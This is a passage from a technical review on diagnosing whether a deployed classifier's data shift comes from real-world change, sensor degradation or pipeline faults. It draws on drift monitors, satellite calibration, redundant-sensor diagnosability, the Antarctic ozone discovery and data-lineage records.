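The monitor gives one of three diagnoses. "Real" means $D$ has risen, and the recommended response is to retrain. "Virtual" means only the inputs have changed, and the recommended response is to reweight or recalibrate. "Incomparable" means the old and new inputs barely overlap.

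The last diagnosis, "incomparable", follows from a limit on $D$. The total information about the batch can't exceed $\ln 2$, so $D$ is at most $\ln 2 - I_x$. If a new satellite makes every image look different, the input-only classifier can identify the batch almost every time, and the labels can add very little. $D$ will then be near zero even if the correct labels have changed completely, because no old images are similar enough to compare. The monitor reports "incomparable" once $I_x$ passes 90% of $\ln 2$, a threshold that Oda chose by judgment. Many monitors would report such a case as a harmless change of inputs, so the extra category is an improvement.

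The tests used artificial streams of 20,000 examples. Three kinds of stream changed halfway through, and a fourth did not change. In ten runs of each kind, the monitor raised no false alarms, detected every change and always identified its type correctly. It needed between 500 and 1,650 examples after the change. Detectors that track only a model's errors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, which an operator would take as a reason to retrain. A detector that compared only inputs missed every change in the labels.

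The results were less clear on real data, a collection of insect recordings with five documented changes that followed a temperature cycle. Every change moved both $I_x$ and $D$. The monitor reports "real" whenever $D$ is high enough, so it would give all five the same diagnosis. Even without temperature data, though, $D$ still showed that three of the periods had nearly the same relation between inputs and labels, with values at or below 0.03.

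Oda also measured how useful the diagnosis is. In the stream where a labeling rule changed, a model that was never retrained had an accuracy of 60.4%, while one retrained after each alarm reached 86.2%. In the stream where only the inputs moved, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. Failing to retrain after a real change therefore greatly reduced accuracy, while unnecessary retraining mostly wasted labels. A team with plenty of labels can tolerate that waste, but it is a serious loss for a team that gets only 2,000 a year.

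### Where WATCH is faster

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, had earlier built a monitor with a similar purpose on the gambling principle of the aircraft monitors. It also needs correct labels. For each new example it computes a score for how badly the prediction missed, and then the share of reference examples that scored at least as badly:

$$p = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\left[v_i \ge v_{\text{new}}\right]$$

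Here $v_i$ is the score of example $i$, the sum includes the new example, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The exact formula breaks ties at random. If nothing has changed, $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler who bets on small values of $p$ will get rich only if the model's errors have become worse.

WATCH's new idea is its use of weights. When the inputs shift mildly, such as toward summer backgrounds, it gives more weight to reference examples that resemble the new inputs, so errors that were already typical of such backgrounds cause no alarm. In a test with photographs, a standard martingale quickly raised an alarm over very slight brightness changes, while WATCH raised one only when the changes were severe.

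A second martingale tracks only the inputs, and comparing it with the score martingale gives the diagnosis. If only the input martingale grows, the shift is mild and the monitor adapts. If only the score martingale raises an alarm, the correct labels have changed. If both raise alarms, the diagnosis is a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting.

On three real datasets, Prinster and colleagues detected changes in the correct answers after 116 to 190 examples on average, with the probability of a false alarm capped at 1%. A method that tracks errors directly took three to five times as long. Standard martingales, which have no weights, were just as fast, so the weights reduce needless alarms but don't speed up detection.

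Oda rebuilt WATCH and ran it on the artificial streams. When the change was strong, WATCH detected a changed labeling rule after 34 to 51 examples and a shift of inputs after 55 to 103, while the two-axis monitor needed hundreds. But WATCH missed three of five subtler changes, in which only a threshold had moved, and detected the other two after 821 and 5,506 examples. It also raised false alarms on two of five streams that contained no change, even at the strictest settings tried. This comparison comes from the developer of the rival method, uses only a handful of artificial streams, and leaves out WATCH's ability to adapt. The difference in speed is probably more reliable than the miss rates, because it favors WATCH, against Oda's interest.

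The two monitors can also give different diagnoses for the same event. Suppose the converted missile flies from a new commercial site, so the background and the correct label change together. Both martingales in WATCH would grow, so it would diagnose an extreme covariate shift. The two-axis monitor would report a real change, as long as the new images still overlapped with the old ones.

### One shift, two mechanisms

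Both monitors sort changes by statistical type, and a broken instrument or pipeline can produce either type. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with another model that predicts which customers will leave, this time at a music service. Recorded listening may fall because customers listen less, in which case they really are more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software fails to match some customers with their listening records and enters zero. Those customers are no more likely to leave than before, so a recorded zero no longer predicts leaving as well as it did, and in the data the fault looks like a change in the correct labels.

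If a label-based monitor reported "real" here, it would be statistically correct, but the recommended retraining would be the wrong fix because the software needs repair. The satellite has the same problem. A badly degraded detector can make launches look like gas flares, which raises $D$ even though the missiles and flares themselves haven't changed.

Leest and colleagues also measured how much a wrong assumption about the source distorts an estimate of the model's current performance. They used two standard methods that need no new labels. Importance weighting assumes that the customers have changed, while optimal transport assumes that only the way their data is recorded has changed. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

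| What really happened | Assume performance is unchanged | Assume the customers changed | Assume the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software failed to match records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

If a method makes the right assumption, its estimates are better than the naive estimate that performance is unchanged, but if the assumption is wrong they are worse, in one case more than three times worse. When both changes occur together, neither method beats the naive estimate. The paper's solution models both changes at once, but it needs information from the software's records about which step failed.

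### Few labels and rare launches

A missile-warning system has plenty of images but few confirmed launches, and correct labels may arrive late. The scarcity is harder to deal with than the delay, which is manageable on its own. When Oda held back the labels by 1,000 examples, the monitor detected real changes exactly 1,000 examples later and shifts in the inputs as quickly as before.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a small supply of labels with the help of a second model. At each step they had one labeled image and 15 unlabeled ones. The second model guesses labels for all of them, and the one correct label serves to estimate how misleading the guesses are:

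$$\hat R = \underbrace{\overline{\ell(f(\tilde x), \tilde y)}}_{\text{unlabeled, guessed labels}} + \underbrace{\overline{\ell(f(x), y) - \ell(f(x), \tilde y)}}_{\text{labeled, correction}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss (1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one), $y$ is a correct label and $\tilde y$ is a guessed one. The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor.

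The method detects harm but isn't designed to identify its cause. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labeled images did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels never raised an alarm during the test. Using 15 extra images per step therefore reduced the number of labels needed from about 800 to about 760, a useful but modest gain. The experiment also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is far too high for missile warning, and a stricter limit on false alarms would have lengthened the delay.

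Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, do look for causes in smaller sets of labeled data. They test whether a shift in inputs or in correct answers has hurt performance in any sizable subgroup, and then which variables could explain the decline. This is easier than measuring each effect precisely, and it can reveal a decline that an average hides. But the subgroup must make up a minimum share of the data. In peacetime, launches are one in 10,000 heat sources, which would be far below any practical minimum.

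The rarity of launches is a problem for the other methods too. Suppose launches rose from one to ten in 10,000 heat sources. With the error rates assumed earlier (99% of launches and 1% of harmless sources labeled as launches), the share of "launch" labels would rise from 1.01% to 1.10%. A sample of 1,000 images, which worked well for the Imperial College group, would contain about ten such labels before the change and eleven after. By a standard calculation, an engineer would need about 100,000 images, or ten days of data, for an 80% chance of noticing the change.

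The two-axis monitor does worse. If the correct label of every launch changed, one image in 10,000 would be affected, and $D$ would be $0.0001 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.00007$. That is far too small to detect, because estimates of $D$ ranged from −0.002 to 0.002 in one of Oda's tests, in which no labels had changed. High-dimensional inputs make detection even harder, because the classifiers then need more examples. In the companion paper, the strongest classifiers were fully reliable with 512 input numbers per example, but only when Oda had 12,000 labeled examples in each batch.

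The guarantees against false alarms also depend on an assumption that early versions of the WATCH paper omitted and Prinster and colleagues have since added. It allows a new example to depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. A wildfire that appears in one frame will probably appear in the next, so raw satellite detections violate this assumption. Engineers could keep one image per fire, but they would then have fewer examples.

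These methods seem best suited to slow changes that affect the common, harmless heat sources. A detector that is losing sensitivity alters thousands of images a day, and many of those images, such as those of known gas flares, are easy to label correctly. Several monitors could then show within hours or days that the inputs have shifted and whether the labels still fit, but not whether the detector or the landscape had changed.

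Engineers could watch for changes that concern launches by running a separate monitor on the heat sources that the classifier labels as launches. In peacetime there are about 101 of these a day, of which one is a genuine launch. A change in the meaning of every genuine launch would then raise $D$ to about 0.007, which is above the noise in Oda's test. But collecting 2,000 examples would take almost three weeks, and somebody would have to find the correct label for each. The monitor would also leave out every launch that the classifier had called harmless.

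## What can reference measurements and redundant sensors settle?

Engineers can sometimes tell whether a sensor has degraded or the environment has changed by using a measurement from outside the system. They can take a reference measurement, either with a trusted instrument or of a target whose true value they know. They can also compare the suspect sensor's reading with that of a redundant sensor, which observes the same thing.

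### Cheap sensors beside an expensive one

From 2017 to 2019, 18 low-cost carbon dioxide sensors ran next to a high-accuracy analyzer at a monitoring station in Dübendorf, Switzerland. *Environmental Variation or Instrumental Drift* (Yang, Bohlin and Oechtering, 2024) uses the data to separate changes in the sensors from changes in the air around them. It covers only 12 of the sensors because the other six had too many gaps in their data.

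Each cheap sensor shines infrared light through a sample of air. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the light, so a weaker signal at the detector means a higher concentration. Temperature also affects the signal, and the sensor has a thermometer so that its formula can correct for this. Let $I$ be the light signal, $T$ the temperature and $c$ the concentration according to the expensive analyzer. Their joint distribution factors into an environment part and an instrument part:

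$$p(I, T, c) = \underbrace{p(T, c)}_{\text{environment}}\;\underbrace{p(I \mid T, c)}_{\text{instrument}}$$

The KTH team defines environmental variation as a change in $p(T, c)$, which describes how often each combination of temperature $T$ and concentration $c$ occurs. It defines instrumental drift as a change in $p(I \mid T, c)$, which describes the sensor signal $I$ at a fixed temperature and concentration. Without the analyzer, $c$ would be unknown and nobody could estimate either distribution.

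Engineers often judge a sensor by its root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference from the reference. That figure depends on both parts. Suppose a sensor is typically off by 10 parts per million (ppm) in mild weather and by 40 ppm in frost, and that these figures never change. If 90% of October's readings come from mild weather, the error for the month is

$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 10^2 + 0.1 \times 40^2} \approx 16 \text{ ppm}$$

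In January only half of the readings come from mild weather, and the error is 29 ppm. Only the weather has changed, but the higher error could be mistaken for a deteriorating sensor. To correct for the weather, an engineer can give each mild January reading a weight of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and each frosty one a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. The weighted January readings have October's mix of weather, and their error is 16 ppm, as it was in October.

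The KTH team did this with real data, using importance sampling. They drew 500 measurements from each month, with weights that spread the temperatures evenly between 0 and 20 °C and the concentrations between 400 and 500 ppm. This fixed the environment part, so any remaining change in the error should come from the instrument part.

This made little difference in most months but a large difference in the two winters. Each sensor's largest monthly gap between the ordinary error and the resampled one averaged 23.2 ppm across the 12 sensors. A technician who recalibrated a sensor using its ordinary error would partly be correcting for winter conditions. Yang and colleagues warn that calibrating for extreme conditions may make a sensor less accurate in normal ones.

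Resampling can't supply conditions that never occurred. If a cold month has only a few readings above freezing, those readings get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable.

A more basic difficulty, which the paper mentions in a footnote, is that humidity also affects the signal but the model doesn't include it. A damp autumn therefore changes $p(I \mid T, c)$ and counts as instrumental drift, even if no sensor has changed. If someone adds a humidity meter and includes its readings among the conditions, the same autumn counts as environmental variation. So whether a change counts as instrumental or environmental depends partly on what people choose to measure. The thermometer could cause the opposite mistake because it is part of the cheap sensor. If it drifted, some of the drift would look like a change in the weather.

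The satellite has the same problem. Moist air absorbs some infrared light, which makes a gas flare look dimmer, much as a loss of detector sensitivity would. Engineers could correct for this if they had good humidity data, but without it they might recalibrate a detector that was working properly.

### Targets with known values

Engineers can't keep a better instrument next to a satellite, so they mostly check its readings against targets of known brightness. In the earlier equation $x = \kappa\beta u$, the pipeline's scale $\kappa$, the sensor's gain $\beta$ and the true brightness $u$ were all unknown, but with these targets engineers know $u$. If a target of brightness 100 still gives a reading of 100, a dimmer plume probably reflects a real change in the scene. If the target gives 90, the sensor or the pipeline is at fault, and engineers can tell which from the raw reading, taken before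 the pipeline changes it.

A sensor with both an offset $\alpha$ and a gain $\beta$ needs at least two targets. Suppose a target of brightness 100 reads 95. That could mean a gain of 0.95 with no offset, or a gain of 0.9 with an offset of 5. If empty space, with a brightness of 0, reads 5, then

$$\alpha = 5, \qquad \beta = \frac{95 - 5}{100 - 0} = 0.9$$

MODIS, the instrument whose crosstalk produced ghostly coastlines, carries several calibration targets. For channels that measure reflected sunlight, it has a solar diffuser, a white plate that reflects sunlight into the instrument, and a separate monitor that tracks how well the plate reflects. For thermal channels, it has a blackbody, a dark surface at a known temperature. MCST's *MODIS IOT Terra Weekly Report* (2026), from the team that calibrates MODIS, gives that temperature as 285 kelvin in mid-August. About nine times a year, the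 satellite rolls to let MODIS observe the Moon.

Built-in tests of this kind check only the part of the chain that the test signal passes through. A known voltage fed in after the detector tests the electronics but not the detector. A lamp behind the lens tests the detector too, but not the lens, so it would miss ice or dirt on the outside. Moonlight is a better test, though a less frequent one, because it passes through nearly everything that light from the Earth does.

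A built-in target can also age. Wang, Morton and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of sensor degradation on the MODIS NDVI time series*, point out that diffusers, lamps and stability monitors all change during a mission. One check is to observe patches of desert that seem to have stayed the same for decades. But if the sand slowly darkened, a calibration that assumed it was stable would make everything else look too bright.

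### A sensor that seemed to show dying forests

The MODIS on NASA's Terra satellite is a good example of an aging sensor whose errors looked like real change. Scientists use it to follow vegetation through the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI):

$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{N - R}{N + R}$$

Here $N$ is the share of near-infrared light that the ground reflects and $R$ the share of red light. Healthy leaves absorb red and reflect near-infrared, so a falling index suggests that vegetation is browning.

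The worst degradation was in the blue channel, which isn't in the formula. Between 2000 and 2010, that channel lost almost 7% of its brightness in nearly straight-down views. The processing software uses blue light to estimate haze, then removes the haze's effect from the other channels. As the blue channel dimmed, the software underestimated the haze and removed too little of its effect. Haze adds more to red than to near-infrared, so the ground seemed to reflect too much red. If a forest really reflects 5% of red light and 30% of near-infrared, its index is 0.714. Measuring an extra 0.2 percentage points of red lowers the index to 0.705.

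Wang and colleagues simulated the whole chain and found that sensor degradation alone would lower the index by 0.001 to 0.004 a year. That false trend was large enough to matter, because earlier studies had reported greening and browning in northern North America of 0.005 to 0.01 a year. When they simulated a false decline of 0.003 a year, the analysis missed almost half of the real increases of 0.006 a year or gave them the wrong sign.

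The Aqua satellite carries the same MODIS sensor as Terra, and the same algorithms process the data from both. For northern North America between 2002 and 2010, Terra's data showed browning over 17.4% of the area and Aqua's over 6.7%. Some steady difference between them is normal because Terra passes over in the morning and Aqua in the afternoon, but that wouldn't make their trends diverge. Where both showed a significant trend, Terra's was lower by 0.002 a year on average, which is within the range the simulation predicted.

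The disagreement showed that at least one of the instruments was wrong, but not which one. Other evidence pointed to Terra. Over stable deserts, Aqua's red, near-infrared and blue channels had changed by less than 2%. *Scientific impact of MODIS C5 calibration degradation and C6+ improvements* (Lyapustin, Wang and colleagues, 2014) reports that Terra's haze estimates over land fell by about 27% per decade while Aqua's didn't change. A network of ground instruments that measure haze from direct sunlight agreed with Aqua. Terra's measurements of ocean color had also drifted from those of Aqua and a separate satellite instrument.

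The trends in Terra's land and atmosphere data weren't obvious until about 2009 or 2010, largely because the calibration equipment also had problems. In May 2003 the door that protects the solar diffuser malfunctioned, and the operators left it open permanently with a screen in place. It is still in that configuration, according to MCST. The diffuser then got much more sunlight and aged faster, which weakened its monitor's signal. The diffuser and the Moon also test the scanning mirror at only two angles, and engineers had wrongly assumed that the mirror's response changed linearly between them. Their later calibration added desert observations at many angles, which removed most of the false trend.

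Lyapustin and colleagues call separating a calibration trend from a real change in the Earth "very challenging and often unproductive". They are cautious even about Aqua, whose vegetation index for part of Georgia fell slightly over 11 years. The sensor, natural variation or the growth of Atlanta could have caused the decline.

### How many sensors identify a fault?

Terra and Aqua illustrate a general rule that computer scientists developed in the 1960s for processors that check one another's results. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies this rule to the perception systems of self-driving cars, the sensors and programs that identify what is around the car.

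In their model, modules test one another. A module may be a sensor or a program, and a test may be as simple as checking whether two outputs agree. Drawn as a diagram, the modules are points and the tests are lines between them. A working module always tests correctly, while a faulty one may give any answer. The system is $t$-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, as long as no more than $t$ are faulty at once. With $n$ modules, this requires

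$$n \ge 2t + 1$$

and at least $t$ other modules must test each one. A further condition rules out groups of modules that have too few connections to the rest.

When three sensors measure the brightness of the same gas flare, we can compare their readings in pairs. A working sensor's reading always differs from a faulty one's, but the readings of two faulty sensors may happen to match.

| Faulty sensors | A and B | B and C | A and C |
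|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| A | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| B | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| C | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| A and C | Disagree | Disagree | Either |

If at most one sensor is faulty, each pattern has exactly one explanation. Readings of 180, 162 and 180 mean that B is wrong. But if A and C might both be wrong in the same way, the flare could instead have dimmed to 162, with only B measuring it correctly. Three sensors can therefore identify at most one fault. With two sensors, $n \ge 2t + 1$ holds only for $t = 0$, so a disagreement shows that there is a fault but not which sensor has it.

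More sensors don't help much without more tests. Five modules could in principle identify two faults, but if they are arranged in a ring and each tests only the next one, they can identify only one. Antonante and colleagues give the example of a localization system with 11 modules that can also identify only one fault.

They suggest adding tests across time, since a car's position can't jump between one moment and the next. In their example, comparing three modules over three consecutive moments raises the limit from one fault to three. This helps less with a degraded sensor than it seems to, because they count each module separately at each moment, so one sensor that stays faulty throughout counts as three faults and reaches the limit by itself.

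### Tests in a driving simulator

Real tests are less reliable than those in the model. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) measured how well diagnosis works with imperfect tests. They ran Baidu's self-driving software, Apollo, in a simulator. The car had a camera, a radar, a lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and a fusion program that combined their results. The monitor ran three tests on each pair of these four outputs, 18 in all, to check whether the two agreed on the number of obstacles, their positions and their types.

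The team listed 16 ways the four modules and their outputs could fail. The number of simultaneous failures the monitor could identify with certainty depended on how reliably the tests detected faults. If a test always failed when anything it compared was faulty, the monitor could identify up to five. If a test might pass only when everything it compared was faulty, the limit was three. If a test might pass whenever anything it compared was faulty, the monitor could not identify any failure with certainty.

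They therefore also tried methods that look for the most probable explanation of the test results. The best of these learned from examples how often each test gives a wrong answer, and it correctly classified 93.3% of the possible failures as present or absent. Assuming that everything involved in a failed test was faulty gave 84.9%. But a crude rule that ranked the modules by reliability and always attributed the failure to the less reliable one reached 92.4%, and it was slightly better than the learned method at identifying which module had failed (85.6% against 83.0%). The learned method's main advantage was fewer false alarms. If an engineer already has a good idea of which sensor usually breaks, a simple ranking seems nearly as good.

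In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, so the comparison failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. All of this was simulated, with sensors that don't age and lenses that don't get dirty, so it is evidence about the logic of the tests more than about real hardware.

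### The low ozone readings over Antarctica

A sudden rise in flagged data can also mean that the instruments have detected something new. In October 1983, instruments on NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite measured extremely low ozone over Antarctica. The usual story is that NASA's software discarded the low values as errors, and that NASA found the ozone hole in its own archive only after British scientists published their discovery in May 1985.

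Pukelsheim, a statistician, tried to trace this story in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). Colleagues had heard it but couldn't supply facts, so he asked NASA. Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, replied that the software flagged doubtful values and never deleted them. He wrote that the myth began when a colleague who wasn't working on ozone processing at the time gave a wrong answer on a television program.

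According to McPeters, the software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units (the standard measure of total ozone) because nobody had ever reported a reliable value that low. The number of flags jumped when the team processed the October 1983 data in the summer of 1984. RealClimate (2017) explains that scientists almost always suspect the sensor first in such cases, and that their first check is to compare its readings with measurements from the ground.

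There was good reason to suspect the sensor, since the satellite was well past its one-year design life, as Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The team nevertheless quickly ruled out an instrument fault and checked the data from the South Pole, the only Antarctic ground station whose data they had. The station had reported a normal 300 units for the same period, but this was wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. Its data for October to December 1983 later proved impossible to correct.

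The team now had two instruments that disagreed and no data from a third to decide between them. The British station at Halley Bay had also measured low ozone, but it didn't send its data to the international archive. In October 1983 a British scientist, Jonathan Shanklin, had written to a NASA center in Virginia to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings. There is no record that his question reached the ozone team in Maryland. In any case, the team didn't process that month's data until the following summer. New readings from the South Pole in October 1984 finally agreed with the satellite. The team says it submitted a conference abstract about the low ozone that December, five months before the British paper appeared.

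Most of this comes from the NASA scientists, who have an interest in correcting the story. It is still more credible than the popular version, which nobody Pukelsheim asked could support. The popular version contains some truth. The software calculated total ozone by comparing each measurement with 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units. It couldn't reliably process values far below that range, and Bhartia and McPeters themselves describe a "large rejection of data". To map the hole, the team had to extrapolate the profiles to lower totals.

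Strange readings may also be errors. Photographic plates from another Antarctic station seemed to show extremely low ozone in 1958, long before the hole is thought to have formed. *Antarctic total ozone in 1958*, a paper in *Science*, rejects these readings because they conflict with other instruments' readings from the same year, with later observations and with theory. A novelty detector could have flagged both the 1958 and the 1983 readings, but comparisons with other instruments eventually confirmed those from 1983 and discredited those from 1958.

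### When sensors fail together

Voting among sensors works only if they don't all make the same mistake. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components at once, and even a small share of such failures can remove most of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose each of two sensors fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail on a given day is

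$$0.1 \times 0.001 + (0.9 \times 0.001)^2 \approx 0.0001$$

or about once in 10,000 days, a hundred times as often. A third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. The earlier calculation, in which a second satellite's flag made a real change the likeliest explanation, relied on the same assumption of independence.

The shared cause can be physical. Nimbus-7 carried two ultraviolet ozone instruments, and within a year contaminants had settled on the optics of both. If both had lost the same share of their sensitivity, comparing them would not have revealed the loss. Similarly, condensation made the cheap sensors in Dübendorf read far too high, so on a damp night a majority vote among several of them and the one accurate instrument at the station could have rejected the accurate reading.

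Shared software is easier to overlook. Both ozone instruments relied on the same standard profiles, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Because Terra and Aqua used the same algorithms, a difference between their readings was more likely to come from the hardware. But an error in the haze correction that affected both equally would have produced the same wrong result in each.

Similar training data can cause two neural networks to make the same mistake. Antonante and colleagues point out that if both give the same wrong label, comparing them can't reveal the failure. Two missile classifiers trained on the same archive might both label a new type of rocket harmless, even if they received data from two working satellites.

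The best protection is to combine sensors that work in different ways. A second infrared satellite of the same design, viewing the same clouds from a similar angle, might well have reported the same false launches in 1983, while a radar would not have reacted to sunlight. Different sensors are harder to compare, however. A radar can help check whether an object is really there, but it doesn't measure infrared brightness, so it can't be used to detect that an infrared sensor has lost a tenth of its sensitivity.

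### Events that only one sensor can observe

The monitor also missed a failure during part of the deer simulation. As the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar and the camera both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test would take into account that an animal which leaves a sensor's view has probably not disappeared.

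Their monitor compares two sensors only in the area both can observe. This is sensible because a sensor that couldn't have detected an object provides no evidence against it. Similarly, in missile warning, if only one satellite covers a launch site, the lack of a second detection doesn't count against the launch. A ground radar can help only after the missile has risen above the radar's horizon, and by then several minutes of warning time may have passed. Very dim or brief events cause the same difficulty even where coverage overlaps, since the less sensitive of two working sensors may miss them.

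For such events, engineers have to rely on what they know about the one sensor. If it recently passed a check on a known target, a fault is less likely, especially a slow one such as drift. The check is much less informative about a spike that lasts three frames, because a detector can pass calibration in the morning, produce a false hot spot at noon and pass again in the evening.

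## What can records of data processing settle?

Reference measurements can show that a sensor has changed. The pipeline behind the sensor is easier to check because it is mostly software, which can record what it does.

Data lineage is a record of where each value came from and what the software did to it. For one image of a heat source, it might include the raw frame, the list of bad pixels, the background the software subtracted and the scale it applied. A version and configuration log records which release of each program was running and with which settings. A validation rule is a condition that a program automatically checks the data against.

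Some validation rules reveal more about the cause of a problem than others. In the focus groups for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, one practitioner's team expected its model to give about 5% of cases a positive label. A jump to 20% would mean something was wrong with either the population or the model, but the team couldn't tell which from the rate alone. A rule about the processing itself is more specific. If 10,000 heat sources enter a program and 7,500 come out, the program has lost the rest, regardless of conditions in the environment. A practitioner from the same company described a filter that had removed a quarter of the data, apparently for months, before anyone noticed. Counting the records before and after the filter would have revealed the loss.

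### Running the raw data again

In the plume example, brightness above the background fell from 180 to 162. A wrong scale, a weaker detector or a cooler rocket could each produce the same image, so no novelty score could separate these causes. If the ground station stores every raw frame, an engineer can run the stored frame through the approved version of the software and compare the result with the image the classifier received.

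| Cause | Raw plume | Raw ground | Image the classifier received | Same frame, approved software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software update multiplies by 0.9 | 200 | 20 | 162 | 180 |
| Detector has lost a tenth of its sensitivity | 180 | 18 | 162 | 162 |
| New rocket burns cooler | 182 | 20 | 162 | 162 |

The last two columns differ only for the software fault. If $h_0$ is the approved pipeline, $h_t$ the current one and $r$ the stored raw frame, the engineer is checking whether

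$$h_t(r) = h_0(r)$$

Both sides use the same $r$, so neither the world nor the sensor can cause a difference between them. In their work on counterfactual model testing, Leest and colleagues similarly compare the values that the same source data produced before and after a suspected change.

If the station also stores the result of each step, the engineer can find the faulty step. When the outputs of bad-pixel correction, background subtraction and cropping all match those of the approved version but the scaled image doesn't, the scaling step is at fault. The version log should then show when that step changed.

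The raw frames also help a little in telling the other two causes apart. The ground reads 18 with the weaker detector and 20 with the cooler rocket, but background subtraction removes this difference from the finished image. One frame is weak evidence, because the ground might really be colder. A loss of exactly a tenth in every frame, over both desert and ocean, would be much better evidence that the detector is at fault.

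Rerunning the data finds only changes since approval, so it misses any error the approved software already had. It also requires raw data. If a satellite processed its readings on board and sent down only the results, engineers on the ground couldn't repeat those steps.

People made a cruder comparison of this kind during the false alarms of June 1980. According to the National Security Archive, commanders called off the alerts because the warning sensors showed nothing unusual.

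### Records that nobody connects

Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for many websites, published a detailed account of a pipeline fault in a working classifier. The classifier scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. At 11:05 UTC on November 18, 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that built the classifier's list of input features then began to return duplicates, and the list exceeded a fixed limit.

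The first errors appeared at 11:28. The software crashed on newer servers, and website visitors saw error pages. Older servers reported no error but scored every request zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors.

Engineers first suspected an outside attack because the network kept failing and recovering, and the company's status page, which runs on separate equipment, happened to go down too. The network kept recovering because the database produced a new list every five minutes and only some parts of the database had received the change that caused the trouble. The engineers were not confident that the list was the trigger until 13:37. The change had come 23 minutes before the first errors, and a rule against duplicate features would have rejected the list.

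Incomplete records of data processing seem to be common. In the focus-group study, only two of the seven sessions involved teams with diagrams of how data flowed through their programs. One practitioner said their team tracked versions but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with changes in the data. That team had spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that imported its data.

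Records can also be wrong, or someone can alter them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how to monitor and audit deployed models. Some of the systems it describes compute a checksum for each dataset, script, settings file and weights file, then combine these into a single checksum that changes if anyone changes a file. This can prove that the files in use match the approved ones, though the approved ones may still contain mistakes. The review found many designs and prototypes but few tests in realistic conditions or over long periods.

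### Causal system maps

In 2025 Leest and colleagues proposed joining such records into a causal system map, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The map includes data, real-world quantities, and conditions that control the processing, such as the software version or the age of a data table. It has three kinds of view:

- The system view contains only the final output of each subsystem. For the satellite, these would be the prepared images, the labels and the alerts. It helps engineers decide which team should investigate.
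- A subsystem view contains the steps inside one subsystem, with the settings and conditions that affect each step.
- The environment view contains causes in the outside world, such as the season or the number of wildfires.

Each quantity $X_j$ on the map has a mechanism, $P(X_j \mid PA_j)$, which describes how it depends on its direct causes $PA_j$. If a quantity has no recorded causes, its mechanism is just its distribution, $P(X_j)$. If the data shift, at least one mechanism must have changed. To find out which, engineers can replace the mechanisms from an earlier period with the current ones in different combinations.

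Suppose a group of gas flares had an average brightness of 200 last month, when the pipeline multiplied readings by a scale of 1. This month the average before scaling is 160 and the scale is 0.9, so the classifier receives 144, a drop of 56. If we change the readings first, they account for 40 of the drop and the scale accounts for 16. If we change the scale first, it accounts for 20 and the readings account for 36. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a total among its contributors, is the average over all possible orders, which gives 38 for the readings and 18 for the scale.

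When a setting, such as the scale, accounts for most of the change, engineers have found the cause. When a processing step accounts for it but none of the recorded settings does, they at least know which step to inspect. A change in the first quantity that the pipeline records is harder to explain. Leest and colleagues call this boundary ambiguous because an internal fault and a real change look alike there. In their example, a company predicts which customers will leave, and the first quantity is a daily count of activity, which could fall for either reason.

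The satellite's records start with the raw reading, which already depends on both the environment and the sensor. The 38 units in the example could therefore come from cooler flares or a weaker detector.

The next step is to check the environment view for an explanation. A service outage, for instance, could explain why customers were less active. If no known outside cause explains the change, the procedure ends with "cannot determine", because the cause may be an internal fault or an outside event that nobody added to the map.

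This step assumes that the recorded data accurately represents the real quantity, which is uncertain when a sensor may have degraded. One improvement would be to add calibration results to the map as a recorded condition of the sensor. The map would then list a loss of gain explicitly, and fewer cases should remain undetermined.

The 2025 paper proposes the approach but doesn't yet evaluate it. Its research plan begins with experiments on simulated systems. The full version of the approach needs lineage for each observation, from collection to final decision, while existing tools mostly follow whole tables or columns. Somebody would have to update the map whenever the system changed, and an outdated map could send engineers to the wrong team.

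### Recreating the fault on old data

A later paper by Leest and colleagues, from October 2026, does report experiments. Their method, counterfactual model testing, estimates how well a model is working when nobody has correct labels for its recent inputs, and how much each possible repair would help. It does this by recreating present conditions on old data with known labels.

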